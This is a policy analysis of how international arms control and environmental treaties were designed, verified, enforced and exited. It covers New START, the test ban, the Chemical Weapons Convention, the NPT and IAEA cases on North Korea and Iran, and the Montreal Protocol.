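The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles. A state that could shoot down incoming missiles might strike first without fear of retaliation, so its rival would build more missiles to get through. The treaty allowed each side two defended sites, and from 1974 only one. The two sides promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and discussed complaints in a joint commission.

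This arrangement dealt with at least one serious breach. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not permit it. The Soviet government denied the breach for years, admitted it in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. No central body ruled on the case. Both governments still valued the treaty, and relations between them had improved.

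The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had unlimited duration, but its exit clause proved more important. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that both this treaty and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty make withdrawal conditional on extraordinary events, which the departing state must disclose. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States, the stronger party, came to regard it as a burden. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice on the ground that it hindered defence against terrorists and hostile smaller states, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. Russia called the decision a mistake but had no body to appeal to.

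START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. It was far more intrusive than the 1972 treaty because American and Russian officials inspected each other's bases. Moscow had resisted international inspectors in 1946 but now admitted its rival's. It probably helped that the inspections were reciprocal and that the findings went to a single government, which already knew a good deal about the host's forces.

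New START lowered the limits to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The new warhead limit was nearly 30 per cent below the one set in 2002, according to Arab News. The treaty allowed a single five-year extension (The Moscow Times, 2026), which President Biden agreed to in 2021.

By then verification had already begun to fail. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, arguing that it could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies sought its defeat in Ukraine. He did not withdraw, and he promised to respect the caps. Russia thus ended the treaty's scrutiny of its own forces while keeping the limits that also restrained the United States. NTI,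 a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, says the losses include the exchange of information and the treaty's joint commission, without which each side is more likely to plan for the worst.

### What has replaced New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no binding agreement has replaced it. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year if the United States did the same. The Associated Press (2026) reported that President Trump rejected the idea on the day the treaty expired and called for a better deal that included China, which had already refused to join. The Associated Press slightly overstated the change when it described the two largest arsenals as free of caps for the first time in more than half a century. The United States had stopped observing earlier limits on offensive forces in 1986, and START took effect only in 1994.

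Informal restraint has partly filled the gap. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Neither government is known to have published such a deal. Wolf (2026), in *Russia agrees to abide by expired New START nuclear arms limits*, reports that a few days later Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Nobody can inspect warheads on missiles to check compliance, and either side can change its mind without notice.

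The promised talks made little progress. Six months after the expiry, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) quoted a source who said that no dialogue was taking place. On 20 October the Kremlin's spokesman said that no treaty framework remained and called for urgent negotiations, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, which cited the Russian broadcaster RT. Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Even if that account is accurate, such a statement does not limit any weapons.

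### The test ban that monitors without being in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It can enter into force only after 44 named states with nuclear reactors have ratified it. This rule was meant to ensure that every important state took part, but it also gave each of them a veto. By the end of 2023, nine of these ratifications were missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification that November, saying it was matching the American position.

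The monitoring network operates anyway. A preparatory organisation in Vienna runs about 300 stations and laboratories that check for shock waves in the ground, sea and air and sample the atmosphere for radioactive traces. It shares the data with all signatories. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017.

States seem to have accepted this central body because it requires so little of them. Its stations detect signals from far away, without access to weapons laboratories, and the data also help with tsunami warnings. The more intrusive power, to send inspectors to the site of a suspected explosion, can't be used until the treaty enters into force. The restraint that the network monitors also partly predates the treaty. The Soviet Union and the United States had stopped testing by 1992 and already knew how to build reliable weapons, so they gave up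 less under the ban than a newcomer would have.

### Chemical weapons: equal duties and central inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the strongest counterexample to the pattern of bilateral limits. Its 193 parties, including all five great powers, may not make, hold or use chemical weapons, and those that had stocks had to declare and destroy them. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the convention gives no state a recognised right to keep the weapon. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague watch the destruction and visit ordinary chemical plants. No country has a veto in the organisation's executive council.

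This was possible because chemical weapons had low military value. Trained troops can protect themselves with masks and suits, wind can carry gas back to the attacker, and the great powers had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. In 1985, before the convention existed, the US Congress ordered the destruction of most of the old American stockpile. The selection argument applies to some extent, since the leading states were giving up a weapon they had already begun to discard.

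The chemical industry also wanted the treaty. In the United States, its main trade association helped shape the inspection rules and lobbied the Senate to ratify. Companies disliked being linked with poison gas. They would also have lost customers if the United States had stayed out, because the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members. These restrictions resemble the penalty on outsiders in Barrett's theory, and here they worked through industry pressure on the government.

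Protecting secrets during inspections was harder to settle. In 1984 the United States proposed short-notice inspections anywhere, with no right of refusal. When the Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, American officials began to worry about their own secret sites. The solution was managed access, under which the host must let inspectors in but may cover equipment, shut down computers and limit which rooms they enter. If it does so, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in some other way.

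Under the final rules, any party can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory. The executive council can stop it only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within twelve hours. On paper, few international bodies have stronger authority over a great power's own territory. But no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century.

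Deterrence may explain part of this record, but governments also have reasons to avoid the procedure. An accuser may have to reveal intelligence, and it looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing, as they might if the host has had several days to clean up. Governments also had milder options. After a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the organisation to confirm the identity of the chemical and did not demand access to Russian laboratories. The United States has also weakened the inspection power at home. Its 1998 implementing law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country.

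The duty to destroy stocks provides better evidence that the convention changed behaviour. Destruction was much slower and costlier than expected, and both Russia and the United States missed the final deadline of 2012. The other parties chose to ask for regular progress reports rather than punish them. Russia declared that it had finished in 2017, and the United States in 2023, after spending tens of billions of dollars. Congress might have funded some of this work without the convention, but both states completed a burdensome task while a central inspectorate monitored them, much as the managerial view would predict.

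Deliberate violation was harder to deal with. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and later used chemical weapons again, and in 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN team that was identifying those responsible. Baruch had warned in 1946 that a veto could protect violators in this way. In 2018 the convention's members partly got around the veto by voting 82 to 24, over Russian objections, to let the organisation name the perpetrators itself. They suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but heavier penalties would still have required the Security Council.

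## What other states accepted: the Non-Proliferation Treaty and nuclear inspections

The superpowers asked almost every other country to forgo nuclear weapons before agreeing on any limits to their own arsenals. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970 with 43 parties. It now has about 190, and only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. For most members, the treaty is binding, has no end date and requires IAEA inspections of their nuclear material. No other security treaty comes as close to placing nearly every country under a long-term obligation run by a central body.

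### The bargain of 1968

The treaty puts states in two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others build them. All other parties promise not to make or acquire them, and must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material.

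The non-nuclear-weapon states received two promises in return. Article IV recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and calls for the exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits all parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline and assigns no international body to check progress.

The Baruch Plan would have placed American plants under the same authority as other countries' plants, but the 1968 treaty does not require the nuclear powers to admit inspectors. West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would burden their nuclear industries while American competitors were exempt. In December 1967 President Johnson therefore offered to open American civilian plants to the IAEA, and the other four nuclear powers later made similar voluntary offers. Each power chooses which plants to list and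 can exclude any site on security grounds, and the IAEA inspects only a few of the listed plants.

### A 25-year trial, then an unlimited term

In their 1967 drafts the United States and the Soviet Union proposed a treaty of unlimited duration. Italy, West Germany and Switzerland were among the states that objected. They could not tell how nuclear technology would develop, whether their alliances would last or whether the nuclear powers would disarm, and a permanent treaty would leave them little leverage if things turned out badly. Koremenos argues that this kind of uncertainty leads states to prefer fixed terms.

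Under the compromise in Article X, the parties would hold a conference after 25 years to decide, by majority, whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. The same article allows a party to withdraw because of extraordinary events if it gives three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council.

The conference met in New York in spring 1995. Canada collected more than 100 co-sponsors for indefinite extension, enough for a majority, while Indonesia and several other non-aligned states preferred a series of 25-year terms. A vote would have bound the losing side permanently against its declared wishes. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, instead assembled a package that the parties adopted without a vote on 11 May.

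The package extended the treaty indefinitely and strengthened the review conferences held every five years. It also listed principles and objectives, including a test ban by 1996 and systematic efforts to reduce nuclear arsenals. Arab states, which objected that Israel remained outside the treaty, obtained a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

The non-nuclear states made a 25-year legal duty permanent, while the nuclear powers mostly gave political promises in return. Governments finished negotiating the test ban on time, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle Eastern zone has not been created. The non-nuclear states also gave up their best leverage, the threat to let the treaty lapse.

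### From the inspector to the Security Council

The IAEA's statute came into force in 1957, eleven years before the treaty. It made the agency responsible for spreading civilian nuclear technology and checking that states did not use its help for military purposes, but gave it no general right to enter a country. Each state grants access in a separate safeguards agreement, which the treaty requires parties without nuclear weapons to conclude.

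Most of these agreements follow a standard text that the agency published in 1972. Safeguards under this text resemble a financial audit. The state declares all its nuclear material and the design of the plants that handle it, and keeps accounts of every change. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they count, weigh and sample, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" soon enough for other states to react. For plutonium, that quantity is 8 kilograms, roughly what a first bomb would need.

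Inspectors on routine visits may go only to agreed points in declared plants, and the state can reject individual inspectors. The agency can ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it normally needs the state's agreement. If the state refuses, the agency's Board of Governors can declare access essential and urgent, but it can't force the state to let inspectors in.

The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has 35 members. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's General Conference elects the other 22 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Under the agency's statute, inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports the case to all members, the Security Council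 and the General Assembly. The Board can make this finding by a simple majority, and no member has a veto. The agency can do little more than withdraw assistance and suspend a state's membership rights, so forcing a state to comply depends on the Security Council, where the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty have vetoes.

Alvira (2026) points out in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* that there is no agreed definition of non-compliance. The agency's staff make a technical assessment, and the governments on its Board then make a decision that can be political. Neither the staff nor the Board has to prove that a state is building a bomb. Under the standard agreement, the Board can act when the agency cannot verify that no material has gone missing. A state therefore can't escape a finding by shutting inspectors out, which gives the central body considerable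 power over governments.

The Board has used the power sparingly. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases of non-compliance up to that year: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. In two of them, the government had already admitted the violations. Romania's post-communist leaders disclosed experiments by the old regime, and Libya had agreed to give up its weapons programme before the Board acted.

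### Iraq and the voluntary upgrade

Iraq had belonged to the treaty since 1969 and regularly admitted inspectors. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council imposed far more intrusive inspections, which uncovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium, the process that raises the share of the isotope used in bombs. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA routinely visited, in buildings its inspectors had no reason or right to enter. The inspectors had checked what Iraq declared, which did not include the weapons programme.

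In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol to close this gap.

| | Standard agreement, 1972 | With the Additional Protocol, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Nuclear material and the plants that handle it | Also uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, and the manufacture and export of key equipment |
| Where inspectors go | Agreed points in declared plants | Also any building on a nuclear site, and other places where questions arise |
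| Usual notice | From 24 hours to a week | 24 hours, or two for a building on a site they are already visiting |
| Main question | Is any declared material missing? | Is the state hiding anything? |

The Additional Protocol is a separate agreement, and a state can fully comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty without it. More than 140 states have brought it into force. Brazil and Argentina have long declined to join, and Brazilian officials have argued that the nuclear powers should disarm before others take on further duties. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it.

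So the obvious remedy remained optional, even though the failure was serious and embarrassed everyone, and most governments supported the remedy. States that want to hide something have the most reason to refuse it. Still, most non-nuclear states accepted more intrusive inspections than their predecessors had agreed to in 1968, after the treaty's 1995 extension had removed their leverage, and the burden on those with nothing to hide was mostly paperwork.

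### Why states joined and stayed

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Nine countries held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (cited in Geo News, 2026). The gap between forecast and outcome doesn't show that the treaty worked, because the selection argument applies fully here and most members may never have wanted a bomb.

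Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to separate the treaty's effect from the prior wishes of its members. They estimated each state's willingness to take on such commitments from its record of joining other treaties, then controlled for that willingness when comparing members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a count of compliant states, but a government's willingness to join treaties is an imperfect guide to whether it secretly wants a bomb. The comparison also rests on rather few non-members, because nearly every country has joined.

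Another explanation is fear of punishment by the United States. Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that the threat of sanctions deterred states from starting weapons programmes. Sanctions can look ineffective because this deterrence is overlooked, while the failures, such as Pakistan and North Korea, are counted. Miller argues that after American laws of the late 1970s made the threat credible, states that depended heavily on American trade or protection no longer started weapons programmes, and only isolated governments with little to lose went ahead. His evidence is a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and case studies of Taiwan and South Korea. South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium in 1976, after Washington threatened to reconsider the two countries' whole relationship.

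If Miller is right, much of the enforcement came from one powerful member acting under its own laws. In Barrett's models, large treaties depend on credible penalties for states that stay out, and here a single state could impose them while keeping the harm to itself tolerable.

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, ask why so many states accept a treaty that favours five of them. In their formal model, the superpowers collude to keep nuclear weapons scarce. Each restrains its own friends because the other does the same, and together they can reward states that join and threaten those that refuse. In 1977, for example, a Soviet satellite found what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, and the Western powers pressed South Africa not to test.

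The three accounts are compatible. A government could join because it had no use for a bomb, stay because it feared sanctions, and still find that the treaty made its neighbours' restraint easier to trust. But the accounts differ on what would make the system fail. If the system depends on cooperation among the great powers, a lasting quarrel between them should damage it more than any flaw in the treaty's text. North Korea and Iran both offer a test of this.

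### North Korea leaves

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not conclude a safeguards agreement until 1992. Inspectors soon found that it had probably separated more plutonium than it admitted, and in February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the treaty. It cited the inspection request and the Team Spirit military exercises, which it called a rehearsal for nuclear war (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, 2011).

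The United States, Britain and Russia, which formally look after the treaty's documents, questioned whether these were extraordinary events under Article X. But the treaty leaves that judgement to the departing state, and no court had authority to review it. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before the notice expired. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors.

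That deal broke down in 2002 when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period ten years earlier. Critics replied that a state cannot suspend a notice and then resume it, and that a new withdrawal required another three months' notice and a new statement of reasons. Even if the critics were right, the notice period would have ended in April 2003.

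The other parties have never settled whether North Korea is still bound by the treaty. Chairs of later meetings took charge of North Korea's nameplate so that nobody had to decide whether to put it on the table. This ambiguity has some use because governments that consider North Korea still bound can call its weapons a breach, and nobody has to concede that a state may cheat as a member, leave, and keep what it gained.

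The Board reported the case to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. Severe sanctions followed, with Chinese and Russian votes, but did not reverse the programme. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. The treaty's exit clause has not led to widespread withdrawal, since only North Korea has ever announced that it was leaving. But it did so while already under investigation, when the other parties most needed it to stay.

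### Iran stays but shuts the inspectors out

Iran has never left the treaty. An opposition group exposed its secret nuclear sites in 2002, and the Board found it in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in early 2006. Council resolutions from 2006 to 2010 required Iran to suspend enrichment and cooperate with the agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). Iran ignored most of their provisions, and the Council responded with sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and close monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, after which Iran gradually exceeded the limits. In February 2021 Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had observed but never ratified.

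In May 2025 the agency completed a long investigation of undeclared sites in Iran. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* judged that the findings clearly showed past violations but gave no evidence of a current secret weapons programme. On 12 June the Board again found Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

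The IAEA Director General's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes what followed. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on steps to resume inspections. UN sanctions returned later that month. In November the IAEA's Board passed another resolution (JURIST, *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status*), and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

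| Board vote on Iran | For | Against | Abstaining | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | Finding of non-compliance |
| February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | Report to the Security Council |
| June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Finding of non-compliance |
| November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Demand for information on uranium and bombed sites |
| June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Renewed demand for information and access |
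| September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Report to the Security Council |

The statute says that the Board "shall" report non-compliance, but this time the Board waited fifteen months. The four Western sponsors of the September resolution listed each postponement in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) and said the Board had wanted to give Iran time to change course. Even when a central procedure makes a step mandatory, its timing depends on a majority of governments.

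A larger difference is that Russia and China supported referring Iran to the Security Council in 2006 but voted against doing so in 2026. After the 2006 referral, the Council acted within months. In 2026 Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Because the two could block any penalty, Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the move "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The procedure was the same as twenty years earlier, but the great powers no longer agreed, much as Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict.

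The agency has lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium. It estimates that before the attacks Iran held 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade. That is enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, but it has been unable to check.

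In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA asked Iran for "incremental steps" towards inspections and noted that inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. At the Board's meeting that month, Iran, China and Russia said inspections could fully resume only if attacks and threats ended, the Hezbollah-run station Al-Manar reported in *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*. On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

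Iran's envoy claims a legal right to suspend safeguards in these circumstances but says that Iran has not used it, according to *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* from Al-Ahed News, another Hezbollah outlet. The Board rejects the claim and insists in its June resolution, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), that a state cannot suspend its agreement unilaterally.

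The envoy also asked whether information from inspections could help to plan new strikes, a fear Soviet leaders had in 1946. The attacks explain why Iran keeps inspectors away from the bombed plants, but not the original finding, which concerned failures to cooperate since 2019. Alvira stresses that such a finding never proves that a weapons programme exists, and objects to its use as a pretext for war. Other governments deciding how much to show inspectors may care less about this legal point than about the fact that North Korea left the treaty, built bombs and has not been attacked, while Iran stayed in the treaty and was attacked.

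### Three failed reviews and a treaty still in force

The parties review the treaty every five years and by custom adopt a final document only by consensus, so a single state can block it. The United States did so in 2015, when it rejected a plan for a conference on the Middle Eastern zone that the 1995 package had called for and that had still not been established. Russia did so in 2022, when it objected to wording about Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russian forces had occupied.

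The 2026 conference ended on 22 May, after four weeks, without agreement on a final document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) cites diplomats who said that the United States insisted on a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and wanted the text to condemn the attacks on its plants. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the draft forward because he saw no consensus. Geo News reported that negotiators had already removed references to North Korea's programme and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START. The document would therefore have been weak even if states had adopted it.

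Do called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026) sees a narrower problem. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, he observes that each of the three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, and he thinks such issues should not be their focus. The longer record gives some reason for calm, because the conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without an agreed document, and membership kept growing after the first two.

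The core duties do not depend on these meetings. Non-nuclear states must still refrain from building weapons, their safeguards agreements stay in force, and the Board can still find a breach by majority vote, as it did in a year when the conference could not agree on anything. The 1995 decision to extend the treaty indefinitely has protected it from these disputes. If the parties had instead extended it for a single 25-year term, it would have expired in 2020, and they would have needed a majority to renew it amid the quarrels that blocked the reviews. They might well have found one, since a majority is much easier to reach than consensus, but hesitant states could have demanded major concessions in return for their votes.

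The system has lost most of its capacity to change. Parties last agreed on a substantive final document in 2010. They can't make the Additional Protocol compulsory without amending the treaty. An amendment requires the consent of all five nuclear powers and every party on the IAEA's Board, and it binds only the states that ratify it. The non-nuclear majority also can't hold the nuclear powers to Article VI. Frustrated by this, 122 states voted in 2017 to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

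A permanent duty that nobody can update may last a long time if most members don't want to break it. The greater danger comes from a few states that could build nuclear weapons and have a particular rival. In 2018 Saudi Arabia's crown prince said his country would develop a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did. His government would need to give three months' notice to leave the treaty.

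## The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has changed many times, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty is so hard to amend that it still has its 1968 text. The Protocol's parties can tighten most of its limits by a majority vote that binds even those that voted against the change. All 198 parties have accepted this rule, and their duties have no end date. Finke, who surveyed how treaties end, found that the ozone treaties set no conditions under which they would lapse.

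### From a convention without cuts to a phase-out

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, drift up to the ozone layer and release chlorine that breaks it down. Some CFCs last for a century or more, and emissions anywhere thin the layer for everyone.

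Governments disagreed about what to do. The United States accounted for nearly half of world CFC use and banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). The European Community thought the science too speculative to justify the cost, and Britain listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, a major producer. From 1983 the United States asked other countries to copy its spray-can ban, which would have added almost nothing to Americans' costs.

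The Vienna Convention of March 1985 reflected this deadlock. It committed states to cooperate on research, monitoring and data exchange but required no cuts, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). Two months later British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1957. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had dismissed the danger as speculation, but in 1986 it endorsed an international freeze. At Montreal in September 1987 the Americans wanted cuts of 95 per cent and the Europeans wanted a freeze. They settled on cuts of 50 per cent.

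| Decision | Limits on the five original CFCs in developed countries | How the limits became binding |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna, 1985 | None | – |
| Montreal, 1987 | 1986 level from 1989; 80 per cent of it from mid-1993; 50 per cent from mid-1998 | Ratification |
| London, 1990 | Zero by 2000 | Adjustment |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Zero by 1996 | Adjustment |

The original text, which the UNEP Ozone Secretariat reproduces as *Article 2*, made the final cut automatic unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise.

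Mostafa Tolba, who led the UN Environment Programme during the negotiations, later called this approach "start and strengthen", according to The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here* (2026). Limited first cuts gave governments and companies experience that made them willing to accept stricter ones. Within five years the parties had moved from halving CFC use to ending it.

### How a majority can bind everyone

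The adjustment rule in Article 2, paragraph 9, as currently published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, lets the parties change the scope, amount and timing of limits on substances the protocol already controls. They may also revise the figures for how strongly each substance depletes ozone or warms the climate. The secretariat must circulate any proposed change at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.

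The parties must first make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the change by two-thirds of those present and voting. This two-thirds must include a majority of the voting developing countries that have special terms under Article 5, and a majority of the other voting parties. Developing countries make up about three-quarters of the membership, so they could reach two-thirds alone, but the separate majorities prevent either group from imposing a change that most of the other group's voters oppose.

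The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it. A party cannot exempt itself by objecting, as it could under an opt-out rule. The decision takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary sends it out, unless the parties choose another date.

The 1987 voting rule favoured large users of the chemicals, because decisions needed the support of two-thirds of the parties, representing at least half of total consumption. The London Amendment of 1990 replaced the consumption requirement and gave developing countries a collective veto, just as the treaty's success began to depend on their participation.

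Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The Copenhagen meeting of November 1992 used both methods. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records that faster cuts for chemicals already on the list bound all parties from September 1993. New controls on methyl bromide, a pesticide, and on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the first substitutes for CFCs, needed ratifications and did not take effect until June 1994. Nearly every country eventually ratified. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin counts 197 ratifications for each amendment before the latest one.

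The parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus, so no government has yet had to obey one that it voted against. The voting rule probably still affects negotiations, because a government that might be outvoted has a reason to trade its consent for something useful while it can. In 2007 the parties moved the end of HCFC production and most HCFC use in developing countries from 2040 to 2030, and in the same decision promised stable and sufficient funding. China, the largest producer, took on a much heavier duty without a new ratification.

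The adjustment rule has never been tested against a great power determined to resist it. Such a state could also withdraw from the protocol on one year's notice once it had been subject to the first CFC limits for four years, though no party has done so.

### Trade bans, extra time and money

From 1990, Article 4 required parties to ban imports of CFCs from states that had not joined, and from 1993 it required them to ban exports to those states as well. Later rules covered refrigerators, air conditioners and other products containing CFCs. A non-member could avoid the bans only by showing that it complied with the protocol's limits.

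The trade bans worked like the penalty on outsiders in the earlier example of 100 countries. They were credible because they did members little harm and protected members' companies from cheap CFCs made elsewhere. They also became more severe as membership grew, because each new party left non-members with one fewer trading partner. South Korea, which had a growing CFC industry and exported many electrical goods, joined in 1992.

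Poorer countries needed other incentives. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had used more than 90 per cent of its CFCs. Article 5 gave developing countries with low consumption per person ten extra years to comply, during which their CFC use could grow up to a limit. But the 1987 text contained only vague promises of aid, and both countries stayed out.

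In London in 1990 the parties set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs that developing countries incur in meeting their duties. They gave it $160 million for the first three years and promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. An executive committee with seven members from developed countries and seven from developing countries runs the fund, so donors cannot control it alone.

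The protocol also ties the duties of developing countries to payment by rich ones. A developing country can notify the secretariat that it is unable to comply because the promised help has not arrived. The parties then decide what to do, and until they decide, they cannot start non-compliance proceedings against that country. This gives donors a reason to keep paying, although nothing compels a particular donor to pay.

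### Did the United States gain by acting alone?

In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the protocol's costs and benefits for the United States. Barrett tabulated the figures, and Sunstein reproduces them.

| Billions of 1985 dollars | Montreal Protocol | The same cuts by the United States alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |
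| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

Nearly all the benefit was better health. The EPA projected that, without controls, more than five million Americans would die from skin cancer by 2165. On these figures, cuts by the United States alone would have returned about 65 dollars for each dollar spent. The agency favoured strict controls and may have been generous with its assumptions, but the cuts would still have been worth their cost unless it had overstated the benefits about 65-fold. The President's Council of Economic Advisers also found that the benefits far outweighed the costs, even using industry's cost estimate.

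The same projections show how little the United States could achieve alone in the long run.

| Projected loss of ozone | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 15.7 per cent | 50 per cent |
| United States acts alone | 10.4 per cent | 49 per cent |
| Montreal Protocol | 1.9 per cent | 1.2 per cent |

The gain from acting alone came mostly from delaying the damage. Growth in other countries' emissions would have outweighed the American cuts. Production might also have moved abroad, which DuPont gave as a reason for including as many countries as possible. The estimate supports the claim that the United States gained by acting alone, but also explains why Washington wanted a treaty.

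Sunstein overstates the case when he concludes that the United States had no incentive to free-ride and had essentially complied before the treaty existed. The protocol measured cuts from 1986, eight years after the American spray-can ban, so the reductions from that ban did not count towards the required 50 per cent. The US government's view of its own interest had also wavered. In 1982 American negotiators indicated that they would not have supported the 1978 ban if they had known then what they had since learned.

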